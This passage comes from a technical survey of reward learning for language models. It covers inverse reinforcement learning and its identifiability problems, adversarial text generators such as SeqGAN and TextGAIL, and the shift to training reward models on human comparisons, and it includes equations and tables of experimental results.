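- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

Any correct explanation must also reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than these. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a physician who wants to heal patients and is good at it from one who wants to harm them and is consistently terrible at it.

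The rest of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is weaker. They also want to show that an observer who prefers simpler explanations would choose the absurd ones over the sensible one. This requires the sensible explanation to be clearly longer, which they only conjecture. They argue that it has to specify the strength of every human bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But an explanation can contain all this and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if goals and biases really produce it. The sign-reversal result doesn't depend on the conjecture and is enough to show that the observer needs some further assumption.

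Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, reached a similar conclusion by considering the easiest version of the problem he could. He assumes a table that lists what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open. More data and more accurate prediction don't help, because a perfect model of the physician also reproduces the mistakes the physician makes on tired evenings. To do better than the expert, a system has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so he calls the model of errors "the main affair".

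He accepts that IRL can work in narrow domains such as driving between two places, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. That limits how much his argument explains. A developer satisfied with answers as good as a physician's can tolerate the physician's errors, which SFT also copies. His argument mainly weakens the more ambitious hope that an inferred reward would let a model surpass its teachers.

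An algorithm can also infer the wrong reward because its model of the expert is wrong. In one of Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans's examples, somebody walks to a café without knowing it has closed, and an algorithm that assumes full knowledge concludes that the person wanted a walk. An equivalent in the medical data would be a physician who skips the kidney question because the patient's chart, which the language model isn't given, shows healthy kidneys.

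In a small simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last one. After six days, a model that assumes rational choice with random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that allows for procrastination never assigns this a high probability. They also imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 percent of the days correctly, and a slightly flawed version of the true explanation could well score lower. IRL that maximises the likelihood of demonstrations may therefore select the wrong reward, even with plenty of data.

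### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong's later post *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short program that searches an artificial agent's code for one part that scores histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If it finds them, it returns the scoring part as the reward. The program can be far shorter than the reward it finds. Applied to a human brain, it would find nothing and return a reward of zero, so a version for people would need built-in knowledge about how people work.

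Another remedy is to watch the expert in several environments. Many rewards explain a driver's routes through one town, but fewer also explain the same driver's routes through a town with different roads. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, Amin and Singh showed that optimal behaviour across a rich enough range of environments removes this kind of ambiguity. This remedy doesn't separate goals from systematic errors, because an expert may make the same errors in each environment. It is also hard to apply to text, where adding a token has the same result everywhere. In robotics, *Masked IRL* (2025) instead adds a verbal instruction to each demonstration. The instruction helps show which aspects of the movement matter, and the demonstration helps interpret the instruction when it is unclear.

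Some recent theory doesn't try to find the one true reward. It works with the feasible set, meaning all the rewards that are consistent with the demonstrations. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply this idea to several imperfect experts. The developer declares a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far expert $k$ falls short of the best possible behaviour. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that a policy earns under the reward $r$, then $r$ stays in the set only if

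$$\max_{\pi}J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every expert }k$$

Each new expert can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. The limits on the experts' errors are assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for, but they are modest because they restrict the size of the errors without describing them. They will usually also exclude the reversed reward, because a competent expert does very badly under it.

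A constant reward still satisfies every limit, because no behaviour falls short when all behaviour earns the same. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the reward in the set under which the experts most outperform a policy known to be worse. For a language model, they suggest using the pretrained model as that policy. This is similar to Ng and Russell's heuristic from 2000.

Kim and colleagues prove that experts who jointly cover a task can reveal the rewards of an ideal expert whom nobody has observed. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each expert knew only one shortcut, and measured how far the ideal policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of experts rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum-entropy IRL.

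The team also ran an experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of up to five experts used one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others. The new method's learned scores ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one in 70.2 percent of cases on average. Maximum-entropy IRL did so in 32.3 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from a constant reward. Maximum-entropy IRL tends to reward frequent behaviour, and when the data include all five experts, four of them get any given tool wrong. Kim and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores, so the result shows only that the new method ranks responses better. A developer would also have to guess or tune the limits $\varepsilon_k$.

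### Whether comparisons escape the ambiguity

For whole answers to a single prompt, the usual case in language-model training, comparisons leave exactly the same ambiguity as demonstrations. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Under the standard noisy-choice model, experts write each answer with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, and annotators prefer the first of two answers with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. The table shows the predictions for three reward functions.

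| Prediction | Rewards (2, 1, 0) | Rewards (5, 4, 3) | Rewards (4, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write A, B, C | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| Annotators prefer A to B | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Annotators prefer B to C | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Annotators prefer A to C | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

Adding 3 to every reward multiplies each exponential by $e^3$, which cancels when each is divided by their sum. It also leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so a developer can't distinguish (2, 1, 0) from (5, 4, 3) with any amount of either kind of data. Doubling the rewards changes the predictions for both kinds of data, but only if the developer knows the noise level.

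In this model, we can calculate the comparisons from the demonstrations. Experts write A 66.5 percent of the time and A or B 91 percent of the time, so A makes up 73.1 percent of those answers (0.665/0.910). Annotators prefer A to B at the same rate.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) covers the general case for tasks with many steps and unlimited data. Demonstrations from a noisily rational expert cannot rule out potential-based shaping, or changes that leave the average reward of every action the same. Comparisons of complete trajectories cannot rule out shaping either, but the potential must be the same in every starting state because the comparisons include trajectories with different starting points. Annotators of language-model output normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so this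 restriction disappears and the rewards for each prompt can include a different unknown constant.

Comparisons can narrow down the reward further if annotators also judge fragments, including a single step against no step. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. With such judgments, unlike comparisons of complete answers alone, a developer could find out whether physicians value the kidney question itself or only the safer dose that follows it.

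These results rely heavily on the assumed noise. An annotator who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the answers, so rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (100, 1, 0) lead to the same choices. If the annotator sometimes makes mistakes, the frequency of those mistakes reveals the size of the difference. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) adds that the reward is easier to identify if annotators are assumed to judge how far a choice falls short of the best one available than if they are assumed to add up the reward collected so far.

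Most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the developer only wants the best policy in the same environment. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) makes the same point about noisy comparisons, which determine the optimal policy as long as the human sees everything that happens. The paper is mainly about humans who see only part of what happens, such as an annotator who reads an agent's final report but not its failed tool calls.

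The constant does cause trouble when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping every training answer that scores above 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality and recommends checking the model on comparisons left out of its training. Zeng and colleagues point out that the constant disappears if the developer knows the reward of one reference answer.

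Absolute judgments can also resolve this ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a reward model that gives each answer both an average score and a spread, which comparisons alone cannot identify. It therefore adds judgments of whether each answer exceeds each of two thresholds. If 84 percent of judgments put an answer above a threshold of 0 and 50 percent put it above a threshold of 1, its average score and standard deviation are both 1.

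Comparisons don't separate goals from errors either, because choosing between two answers is also behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it. An annotator who keeps choosing the longer answer may value detail or may mistake length for quality. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes this criticism of RLHF in general. It cites agreement rates of 63 to 77 percent among annotators and between annotators and researchers, yet the usual method fits one reward function to everyone's choices.

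### Which answers get judged

The equivalence in the table depends on a strong assumption about demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues note that the model requires a complete list of the available answers, as if the expert had chosen from all of them, which no physician does. Suppose experts say yes half of the time, in 100 equally common wordings, and say no the other half, always in the same words. With a uniform reference policy, the model scores "no" higher than each wording of "yes" by $\log 100$, or about 4.6 points, though an annotator who compared the two directly might find them equally good. Using a pretrained model as the reference policy corrects much of this error if the pretrained model spreads its probability over the wordings in the same way.

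Limited data make a larger difference. Suppose the table had two more answers, both bad, D with a reward of −8 and E with a reward of −10. Experts would write D about once in 33,000 demonstrations and E about once in 245,000, so a realistic set of demonstrations would almost never show which is worse. Annotators who saw D and E side by side would prefer D 88 percent of the time, and a few dozen judgments would be enough to show that E is worse.

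If the model writes D and E, IRL lowers the reward of both, but with few demonstrations, their order depends mostly on how the reward network generalises. Reinforcement learning needs that order because a model that writes poor answers has to improve by moving to slightly better ones. With comparisons, unlike demonstrations, a developer can ask annotators about the answers the model actually writes, including the bad ones. Reward ambiguity as such doesn't explain the turn to comparisons, because both kinds of data leave the same constant undetermined.

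## 2017 to 2021: text generators trained against a learned reward

Researchers tried learned rewards on text before RLHF became standard. From late 2016 they trained text generators against discriminators, and in 2018 one group explicitly framed the task as maximum-entropy IRL. These experiments used only human-written text, the same data as ordinary language-model training, so they test whether a learned reward makes better use of demonstrations than plain imitation. The models were tiny by today's standards, and most generated single sentences.

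### Exposure bias

During maximum-likelihood training, a model predicts each word of a human text from the human words before it, but when it generates text, it continues from its own words. Researchers call this mismatch, and the harm they expected from it, exposure bias. It is the text version of compounding errors in behavioural cloning.

An early remedy, scheduled sampling, replaced some of the human words in the training context with the model's own, but still trained the model to predict the next human word, which might no longer fit. If the human text is "take it with food" and the model puts "two" in place of "it", training still pushes the model to write "with" next. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that scheduled sampling is inconsistent, meaning it can settle on the wrong model even with unlimited data.

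The other option was to let the model write a whole text and then score it. Translation researchers could use BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference translation. A poem or a chat reply has no single reference, so researchers needed another way to score it.

### SeqGAN and the discriminator's score

Yu and colleagues' SeqGAN takes its reward from a discriminator. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator and a discriminator against each other, were already producing good images. An image generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel slightly. Tokens are discrete, so a text generator can't move one slightly from "two" towards "three". SeqGAN therefore treats the generator as a policy and rewards it with $D(y)$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the finished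 text $y$.

The policy gradient for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}Q(y_{<t},y_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $Q$ is the score that the text can expect after token $y_t$. The discriminator only judges finished texts, so SeqGAN estimates $Q$ with rollouts. It lets the generator complete the unfinished text several times and averages the discriminator's scores. A 20-token text has 19 unfinished beginnings, so 16 completions of each would mean writing 304 extra texts to learn from one.

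Even then the gradient is noisy. Suppose completions after a good token score 0.55 on average and completions after a mediocre one score 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Distinguishing the two tokens with reasonable confidence takes about 290 completions of each. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes a choice between estimators that are right on average but have high variance and smoother ones that are biased.

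SeqGAN started from a generator already trained by maximum likelihood, then alternated between generator and discriminator updates. The results depended heavily on the ratio of the two. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading.

Yu and colleagues ran their main test on an artificial language. A small recurrent network with random weights, called the oracle, generated 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as training data. Because the oracle gives an exact probability for any sequence, the researchers could score each generator by the average negative log-probability of its output under the oracle, where lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, scheduled sampling 8.99 and maximum likelihood 9.04. The researchers also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge whether 60 short poems were written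 by humans or machines. The experts judged 54 percent of SeqGAN's poems to be human-written, compared with 42 percent of the maximum-likelihood model's and 60 percent of the real ones.

### Text generation as maximum-entropy IRL

In *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018) identified two problems with these methods. When a discriminator easily spots generated texts, it gives nearly all of them the same low score, which leaves the generator nothing to learn from. Adversarial generators also tend towards mode collapse, repeating a few safe patterns.

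Their solution was the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, with a small neural network that assigns a reward to each word in its context. The reward of a text is the sum of its words' rewards.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. The reward step raises the reward of human texts and lowers that of generated ones, with the samples weighted as in guided cost learning.
2. The generator step follows the policy gradient towards higher reward plus an entropy bonus, which discourages mode collapse. The immediate reward needs no rollouts, but the method still samples completions to estimate the reward of later words.

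Shi and colleagues also started from a likelihood-trained generator. They got their best results with a 10-to-1 ratio of reward training to generator training.

They tested the method on the artificial language, 80,000 image captions and 80,000 sentences from film reviews. For the real text, they used BLEU in both directions. Forward BLEU measures quality by scoring generated sentences against real ones. Backward BLEU scores real sentences against generated ones, so it drops if the generator leaves out much of what people write. They also showed 20 people 20 sentences from each method and asked whether each sentence was real. LeakGAN, one of the rivals, is an adversarial method that passes some of the discriminator's internal features to the generator.

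| Test | Maximum likelihood | SeqGAN | LeakGAN | IRL | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle score, 20 tokens (lower is better) | 9.04 | 8.74 | 7.04 | 6.91 | 5.75 |
| Oracle score, 40 tokens (lower is better) | 10.41 | 10.31 | 7.20 | 7.08 | 4.07 |
| Captions, forward BLEU-4 | 0.498 | 0.511 | 0.699 | 0.586 | 0.598 |
| Captions, backward BLEU-4 | 0.551 | 0.513 | 0.549 | 0.660 | 0.649 |
| Captions judged real | 20.5% | 45.0% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 72.5% |

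For the film reviews, people judged 46 percent of the IRL sentences to be real, compared with 70 percent of the genuine ones. So in 2018, IRL looked like a large improvement on maximum likelihood.

### Fairer tests

Two evaluations from the same year cast doubt on those results. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, objected that researchers usually reported only their best run, even though the results of adversarial training depend heavily on its settings and random starting point. They tried 100 randomly chosen settings for each method, then retrained it seven times with the best settings, using 600,000 short sentences. None of the GANs was convincingly better than an ordinary language model.

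The closest was a bare version of SeqGAN without rollouts. Human raters gave its sentences 3.49 out of 5 and the language model's 3.37, a difference within the noise. Real sentences got 4.27. To measure what the generators left out, Semeniuta and colleagues trained a new language model on each generator's output and tested it on real text. The bare SeqGAN scored 94.6 and the language model 80.3, where lower is better. The version with rollouts did worse on both measures.

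In the search over settings, results by one of the main measures were best with the lowest learning rate for adversarial training, which in practice left the pretrained generator unchanged. BLEU scores had not revealed such problems. One GAN wrote sentences like "a young woman is sitting on a into into" but scored 0.197, against 0.204 for the language model.

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, found a simpler reason why likelihood training had looked weak. Anyone sampling from a language model can choose a temperature $\alpha$, which changes the probability of each token to

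$$\pi_\alpha(y_t\mid y_{<t})\propto\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})^{1/\alpha}$$

A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens, so the text becomes cleaner but less varied. Adversarial training lowers the generator's entropy by itself, and Caccia and colleagues saw the entropy drop sharply as soon as that training began. The earlier studies had left the likelihood model at a temperature of 1, so they were in effect comparing it with GANs at a lower temperature.

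The oracle score rewards this directly. If $p$ is the oracle's distribution and $q$ the generator's, the score is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+H(q)$$

and a generator can lower it either by matching the oracle better or just by reducing its own entropy $H(q)$. Take the three answers that experts give with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A generator that matches them exactly scores 0.90. At a temperature of 0.5 the same generator gives the answers with probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 and scores 0.69. One that always gives the first answer scores 0.51, the best possible.

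On the artificial language, where lower scores are better, Caccia and colleagues' likelihood model scored 9.40 at temperature 1 and 5.50 at temperature 0.4. Shi and colleagues had reported 6.91 for IRL. At a temperature close to zero, the likelihood model wrote the same sequence again and again and scored 4.58. Both low-temperature scores are better than the real data's 5.75, which is a good reason not to trust the measure.

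To compare methods fairly, Caccia and colleagues sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. They built a GAN from the best ideas in earlier papers and tried 300 settings for it, six times as many as for the likelihood model. The likelihood model still had better quality at every level of diversity. The table gives some of their figures for single temperatures. Self-BLEU measures how much a generator's sentences overlap with one another, so lower values mean more variety.

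| Generator | News: BLEU-5 | News: Self-BLEU-5 | Captions: BLEU-5 | Captions: Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Training data | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

On news, the likelihood model at a temperature of 0.8 beat LeakGAN on both quality and variety. SeqGAN's news sentences were more varied but much worse, so likelihood training's advantage over SeqGAN is clear only when they are compared across the full range of temperatures.

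There is less evidence against Shi and colleagues' method than against the GANs. Caccia and colleagues compared it only by its published oracle score. On captions, the method had beaten maximum likelihood on both forward and backward BLEU. Lowering the temperature alone wouldn't be expected to do that, because it trades variety for quality. But Shi and colleagues ran the competing methods from published code, and Semeniuta and colleagues had just shown how much careful tuning matters, so the caption result may have been a real gain over a badly tuned baseline.

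### The size of the problem

If exposure bias did serious damage, methods that avoid it should have had a clearer advantage. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured it directly. The researchers trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue both human-written text and text it had generated itself. Exposure bias should make the continuations of the model's own text worse, and the gap should widen as the text gets longer.

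The gap was about 1 percent on automatic measures of quality and did not widen. Raters scored the next 20 words 3.61 out of 5 for quality when the preceding 60 words were human text, and 3.59 when they were the model's own. Ratings for how well the continuation fitted the context differed by about 3 percent. Shuffling the words of the earlier text lowered the quality of the continuation by 6 to 10 percent, but the effect faded as the model kept writing.

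This weakens the original motive for adversarial training, at least for text of this kind. A Wikipedia article can continue in many acceptable ways, and the raters judged grammar, information and logic without checking facts. Raters using these criteria could miss a wrong dose that a model recommends and explains fluently.

The theoretical case against likelihood training was also weaker than its critics suggested. Schmidt (2019) argues in *Generalization in Generation* that training on human contexts follows directly from maximising the likelihood of a model that writes one word at a time. He and colleagues add that this objective minimises the KL divergence between human text and the model's own samples, so a perfect fit would leave no mismatch between the two.

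A learned reward could still have another advantage. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues repeat a known identity that turns likelihood training into a special case of reinforcement learning. If $p^*$ is the distribution of human text and the reward is $p^*(y)/\pi(y)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{p^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

If a finite dataset replaces $p^*$, this reward is zero for every text outside the dataset, but a discriminator can generalise and give a sensible score to a good sentence outside it.

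ScratchGAN was an attempt to see how far a learned reward could go without likelihood training first. Its discriminator scored every token, because an untrained generator's sentences are so obviously fake that a single score at the end gives the generator nothing to learn from. Large batches reduced the noise in the gradient. ScratchGAN came close to maximum likelihood on measures of quality and diversity, but it did much worse on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. Its perplexity on held-out news was 154, compared with 42 for the likelihood model. It wrote plausible sentences but gave far too little probability to many real ones. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) concluded that adversarial learning hurts performance.

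### Learned weights for hand-written rewards

A discriminator has to learn from scratch what makes text good. In *How Helpful is Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Table-to-Text Generation?*, Ghosh, Qi and colleagues (2021) instead returned to Abbeel and Ng's approach, in which people choose the features and IRL learns only their weights. The task was to turn a table of facts about a person or animal into a short description. The features included the share of facts mentioned, fluency, the absence of repetition, and BLEU.

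On a combined score of overlap with the human descriptions, likelihood training reached 30.40, ordinary reinforcement learning with BLEU as its reward reached 34.17, and the best IRL version reached 34.38. Nearly all of the improvement came from training on a reward, since learning the reward instead of using BLEU added only 0.21 points.

The weights also failed to converge. IRL raises a feature's weight as long as the human text has more of that feature than the model's text. BLEU measures overlap with the human text, so the human text always gets the maximum score, and the model can match that score only by copying the text word for word. The weight on BLEU therefore kept growing at the expense of the others. Scaling down the human text's BLEU score reduced BLEU's share of the total weight from 0.72 to 0.45 in one version, but the method no longer optimised a fixed objective.

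Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards helped with kinds of people not seen in training, using only features that need no reference text. A system trained on politicians and tested on athletes scored 21.04 with IRL and 18.59 with fixed weights. One trained on athletes and tested on academics did worse with IRL, at 22.25 against 24.43. In a related paper, *Mapping Language to Programs using Multiple Reward Components with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghosh and Srivastava (2021) report that human evaluators preferred the IRL system's programs to those of an ordinary reinforcement-learning system.

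### TextGAIL and pretrained models

All the adversarial methods so far had used small networks trained on a single dataset. In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2021) suspected that the discriminators in these methods had learned too little about language to give useful rewards. They applied GAIL, the adversarial imitation method from robotics, with two pretrained models. The generator was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator was RoBERTa, a model of similar size that encodes text but doesn't generate it.

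Pretraining alone was not enough. SeqGAN with pretrained models diverged, so Wu and colleagues added three stabilising devices:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, limited how far each update could move the generator.
- Human texts made up 30 percent of the generator's training batches at first, with a fixed high reward, and their share then declined.
- The discriminator saw a human text and a generated text for the same prompt and estimated which was more realistic, instead of judging each text alone.

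The last device closely resembles the reward models of RLHF. A softmax over two scores equals $\sigma$ applied to their difference, so TextGAIL fitted its discriminator with the formula for comparisons. The human text automatically counted as the better answer.

Removing PPO raised the perplexity on one task from 14.85 to 111, and removing the human texts raised it to 133. Using an ordinary discriminator raised it only to 17.26.

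Wu and colleagues compared TextGAIL with the same GPT-2 fine-tuned by maximum likelihood, which is SFT. They varied the temperature as Caccia and colleagues had recommended, and they asked crowd workers to choose between outputs:

| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred likelihood training | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an image caption | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Write a news sentence | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
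| Write a sentence using three given words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Write the ending of a short story | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. Those two tasks include a prompt, so they are the closest to what a chatbot does, and they suit a discriminator that compares two texts for the same prompt. The discriminator had learned something about sense as well as style. In a separate test, it picked the sensible ending of a story 79 percent of the time, while the likelihood-trained GPT-2, which chose the more probable ending, was right 70 percent of the time. Without pretraining, the discriminator did no better than guessing.

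So by 2021 a learned reward had beaten SFT on two tasks, using nothing but demonstrations. It still didn't displace SFT, and the published results suggest some reasons. TextGAIL took about 4.5 times as long to train, mainly because the generator had to write its texts one token at a time. That is a modest price, since most of the experiments finished within a day on a single consumer graphics card. The dependence on several stabilising devices was probably a bigger deterrent, as SFT needs none of them. (More stable versions of adversarial training for large models appeared only in 2025 and 2026.)

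The gains also came on very short texts: story endings and sentences built from three given words, which averaged about 11 words. The advantage disappeared on news sentences, which averaged 27 words. Wu and colleagues thought this might be because longer texts are harder for the discriminator to judge. Developers therefore had little reason to expect TextGAIL to improve answers of several hundred words, and they could get a clear improvement by using SFT on a larger pretrained model.

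## 2017 to 2022: comparisons and supervised imitation become the standard recipe

When TextGAIL beat SFT on two small tasks in 2021, researchers at OpenAI had already spent four years training models on human comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) mentions IRL as an option when demonstrations are available, but sets it aside because some behaviours are hard for people to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's. The reason it gives for preferring comparisons does not involve compute or ambiguous rewards.

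### Judging what nobody can demonstrate

A person who could never steer such a robot through a backflip can still see which of two attempts comes closer to one. Christiano and colleagues' method asks no more of people than that. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to collect reward from the current reward network.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip or calls them equal. If the person can't compare them, the program discards the pair.
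3. Supervised learning fits the reward network to all the judgments collected so far.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human judgments per task were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human judgments each. With 3,300 judgments that a program generated from the true score, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and Beam Rider, but it never did on Space Invaders or Breakout. On Q\*bert, with human judgments, the policy couldn't get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

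The more persuasive results came from tasks that had no reward function. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat, using 900 judgments and less than an hour of their own time. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 judgments.

Contractors took three to five seconds per judgment. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 labels take about 5 hours, which comes to roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents per label. The computing for one Atari run cost about $25, so human feedback had become about as cheap as computing, at least for two-second clips of video games.

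### How the normaliser cancels

Suppose two answers to a prompt $x$ have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. (For a clip, add up the rewards of all its moments.) Christiano and colleagues assume that a person prefers the first with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Only the difference matters, as in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Fitting the reward model means making the recorded judgments as probable as possible, which gives the comparison loss:

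$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_{\text{better}})-r_\phi(x,y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

The same formula follows from the maximum-entropy model used in IRL, which gives each answer the probability $e^{r}/Z_\phi(x)$. If the choice is limited to two answers, the probability of the first is

$$\frac{e^{r_1}/Z_\phi(x)}{e^{r_1}/Z_\phi(x)+e^{r_2}/Z_\phi(x)}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

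and the normaliser cancels. The sum over more than $10^{510}$ possible answers is gone, and the loss no longer refers to any policy. A developer can fit the reward model as an ordinary classifier on a file of recorded judgments.

The gradient shows what has taken the policy's place. If $\Delta$ is the current reward gap between the better and the worse answer, a single comparison changes the reward in the direction

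$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\Big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_{\text{better}})-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_{\text{worse}})\Big]$$

The gradient for training a reward model on comparisons has the same form as the maximum-entropy IRL gradient, except that a rejected answer replaces the samples from the current optimal policy. Demonstrations don't include rejected answers, so IRL has to keep generating those samples.

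Recorded comparisons also don't go stale the way a recorded policy term does. If annotators prefer answer A to answer B in 73.1 percent of cases, fitting the same comparisons repeatedly brings the reward gap $\Delta$ between A and B to 1 and leaves it there. If annotators are unanimous, the gap keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because each update is scaled by $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which falls from 0.5 at a gap of zero to 0.018 at a gap of 4. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which limits how much one careless click can distort the reward.

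A reward model trained as a classifier on fixed data is also easy to check, because the developer can hold back some judgments and measure how often the model predicts them correctly. Accuracy is not a comparable check on GAIL's discriminator, because it falls to 50 percent when the policy succeeds.

Comparisons make the alternation between reward and policy less frequent but don't eliminate it, because a reward model fitted to the clumsy behaviour of an early policy may be wrong about a better one. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their judgments at the beginning of training, the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. They concluded that people need to keep judging while the policy learns.

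### Demonstrations and rankings together

Researchers soon tried to get the benefits of both comparisons and demonstrations. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time, since a choice between two clips carries at most one bit. A policy that explores at random also produces few clips worth comparing.

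Their agent therefore starts by imitating recorded human games. It then trains on a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons per game, most of which a program supplied from the true score. The combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and played better than the human demonstrator in two. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. On two games that are hard to explore, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress.

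By 2018, one variant had successfully combined comparisons with a form of IRL. It paired clips of the early policy with clips of the demonstrations and automatically labeled the demonstration as better, a method Ibarz and colleagues describe as closely related to GAIL. On Private Eye, training on comparisons seriously damaged the imitated policy unless the team added these automatic labels. The later recipe for language models follows the same steps in the same order (imitate, compare, fit a reward, reinforce) but omits the automatic labels.

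*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) addressed a more basic limit of IRL. IRL fits a reward under which the demonstrator seems close to optimal, so the trained policy ends up at about the demonstrator's level. The paper's method, T-REX, takes several demonstrations of uneven quality, ranked from worst to best. It cuts them into excerpts and fits a reward with the comparison loss, assuming that an excerpt from a higher-ranked demonstration is better. A constant reward can't reproduce any such ranking, and fitting the reward requires no access to the game.

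The experiments used 12 recordings of a partly trained agent for each Atari game. Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, but excerpts from them made 6,000 pairs for most games. The table shows scores on four of the eight games. The cloning method had no access to the demonstrator's actions, whereas GAIL had access to them and received ten recordings from the best agent.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
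|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |

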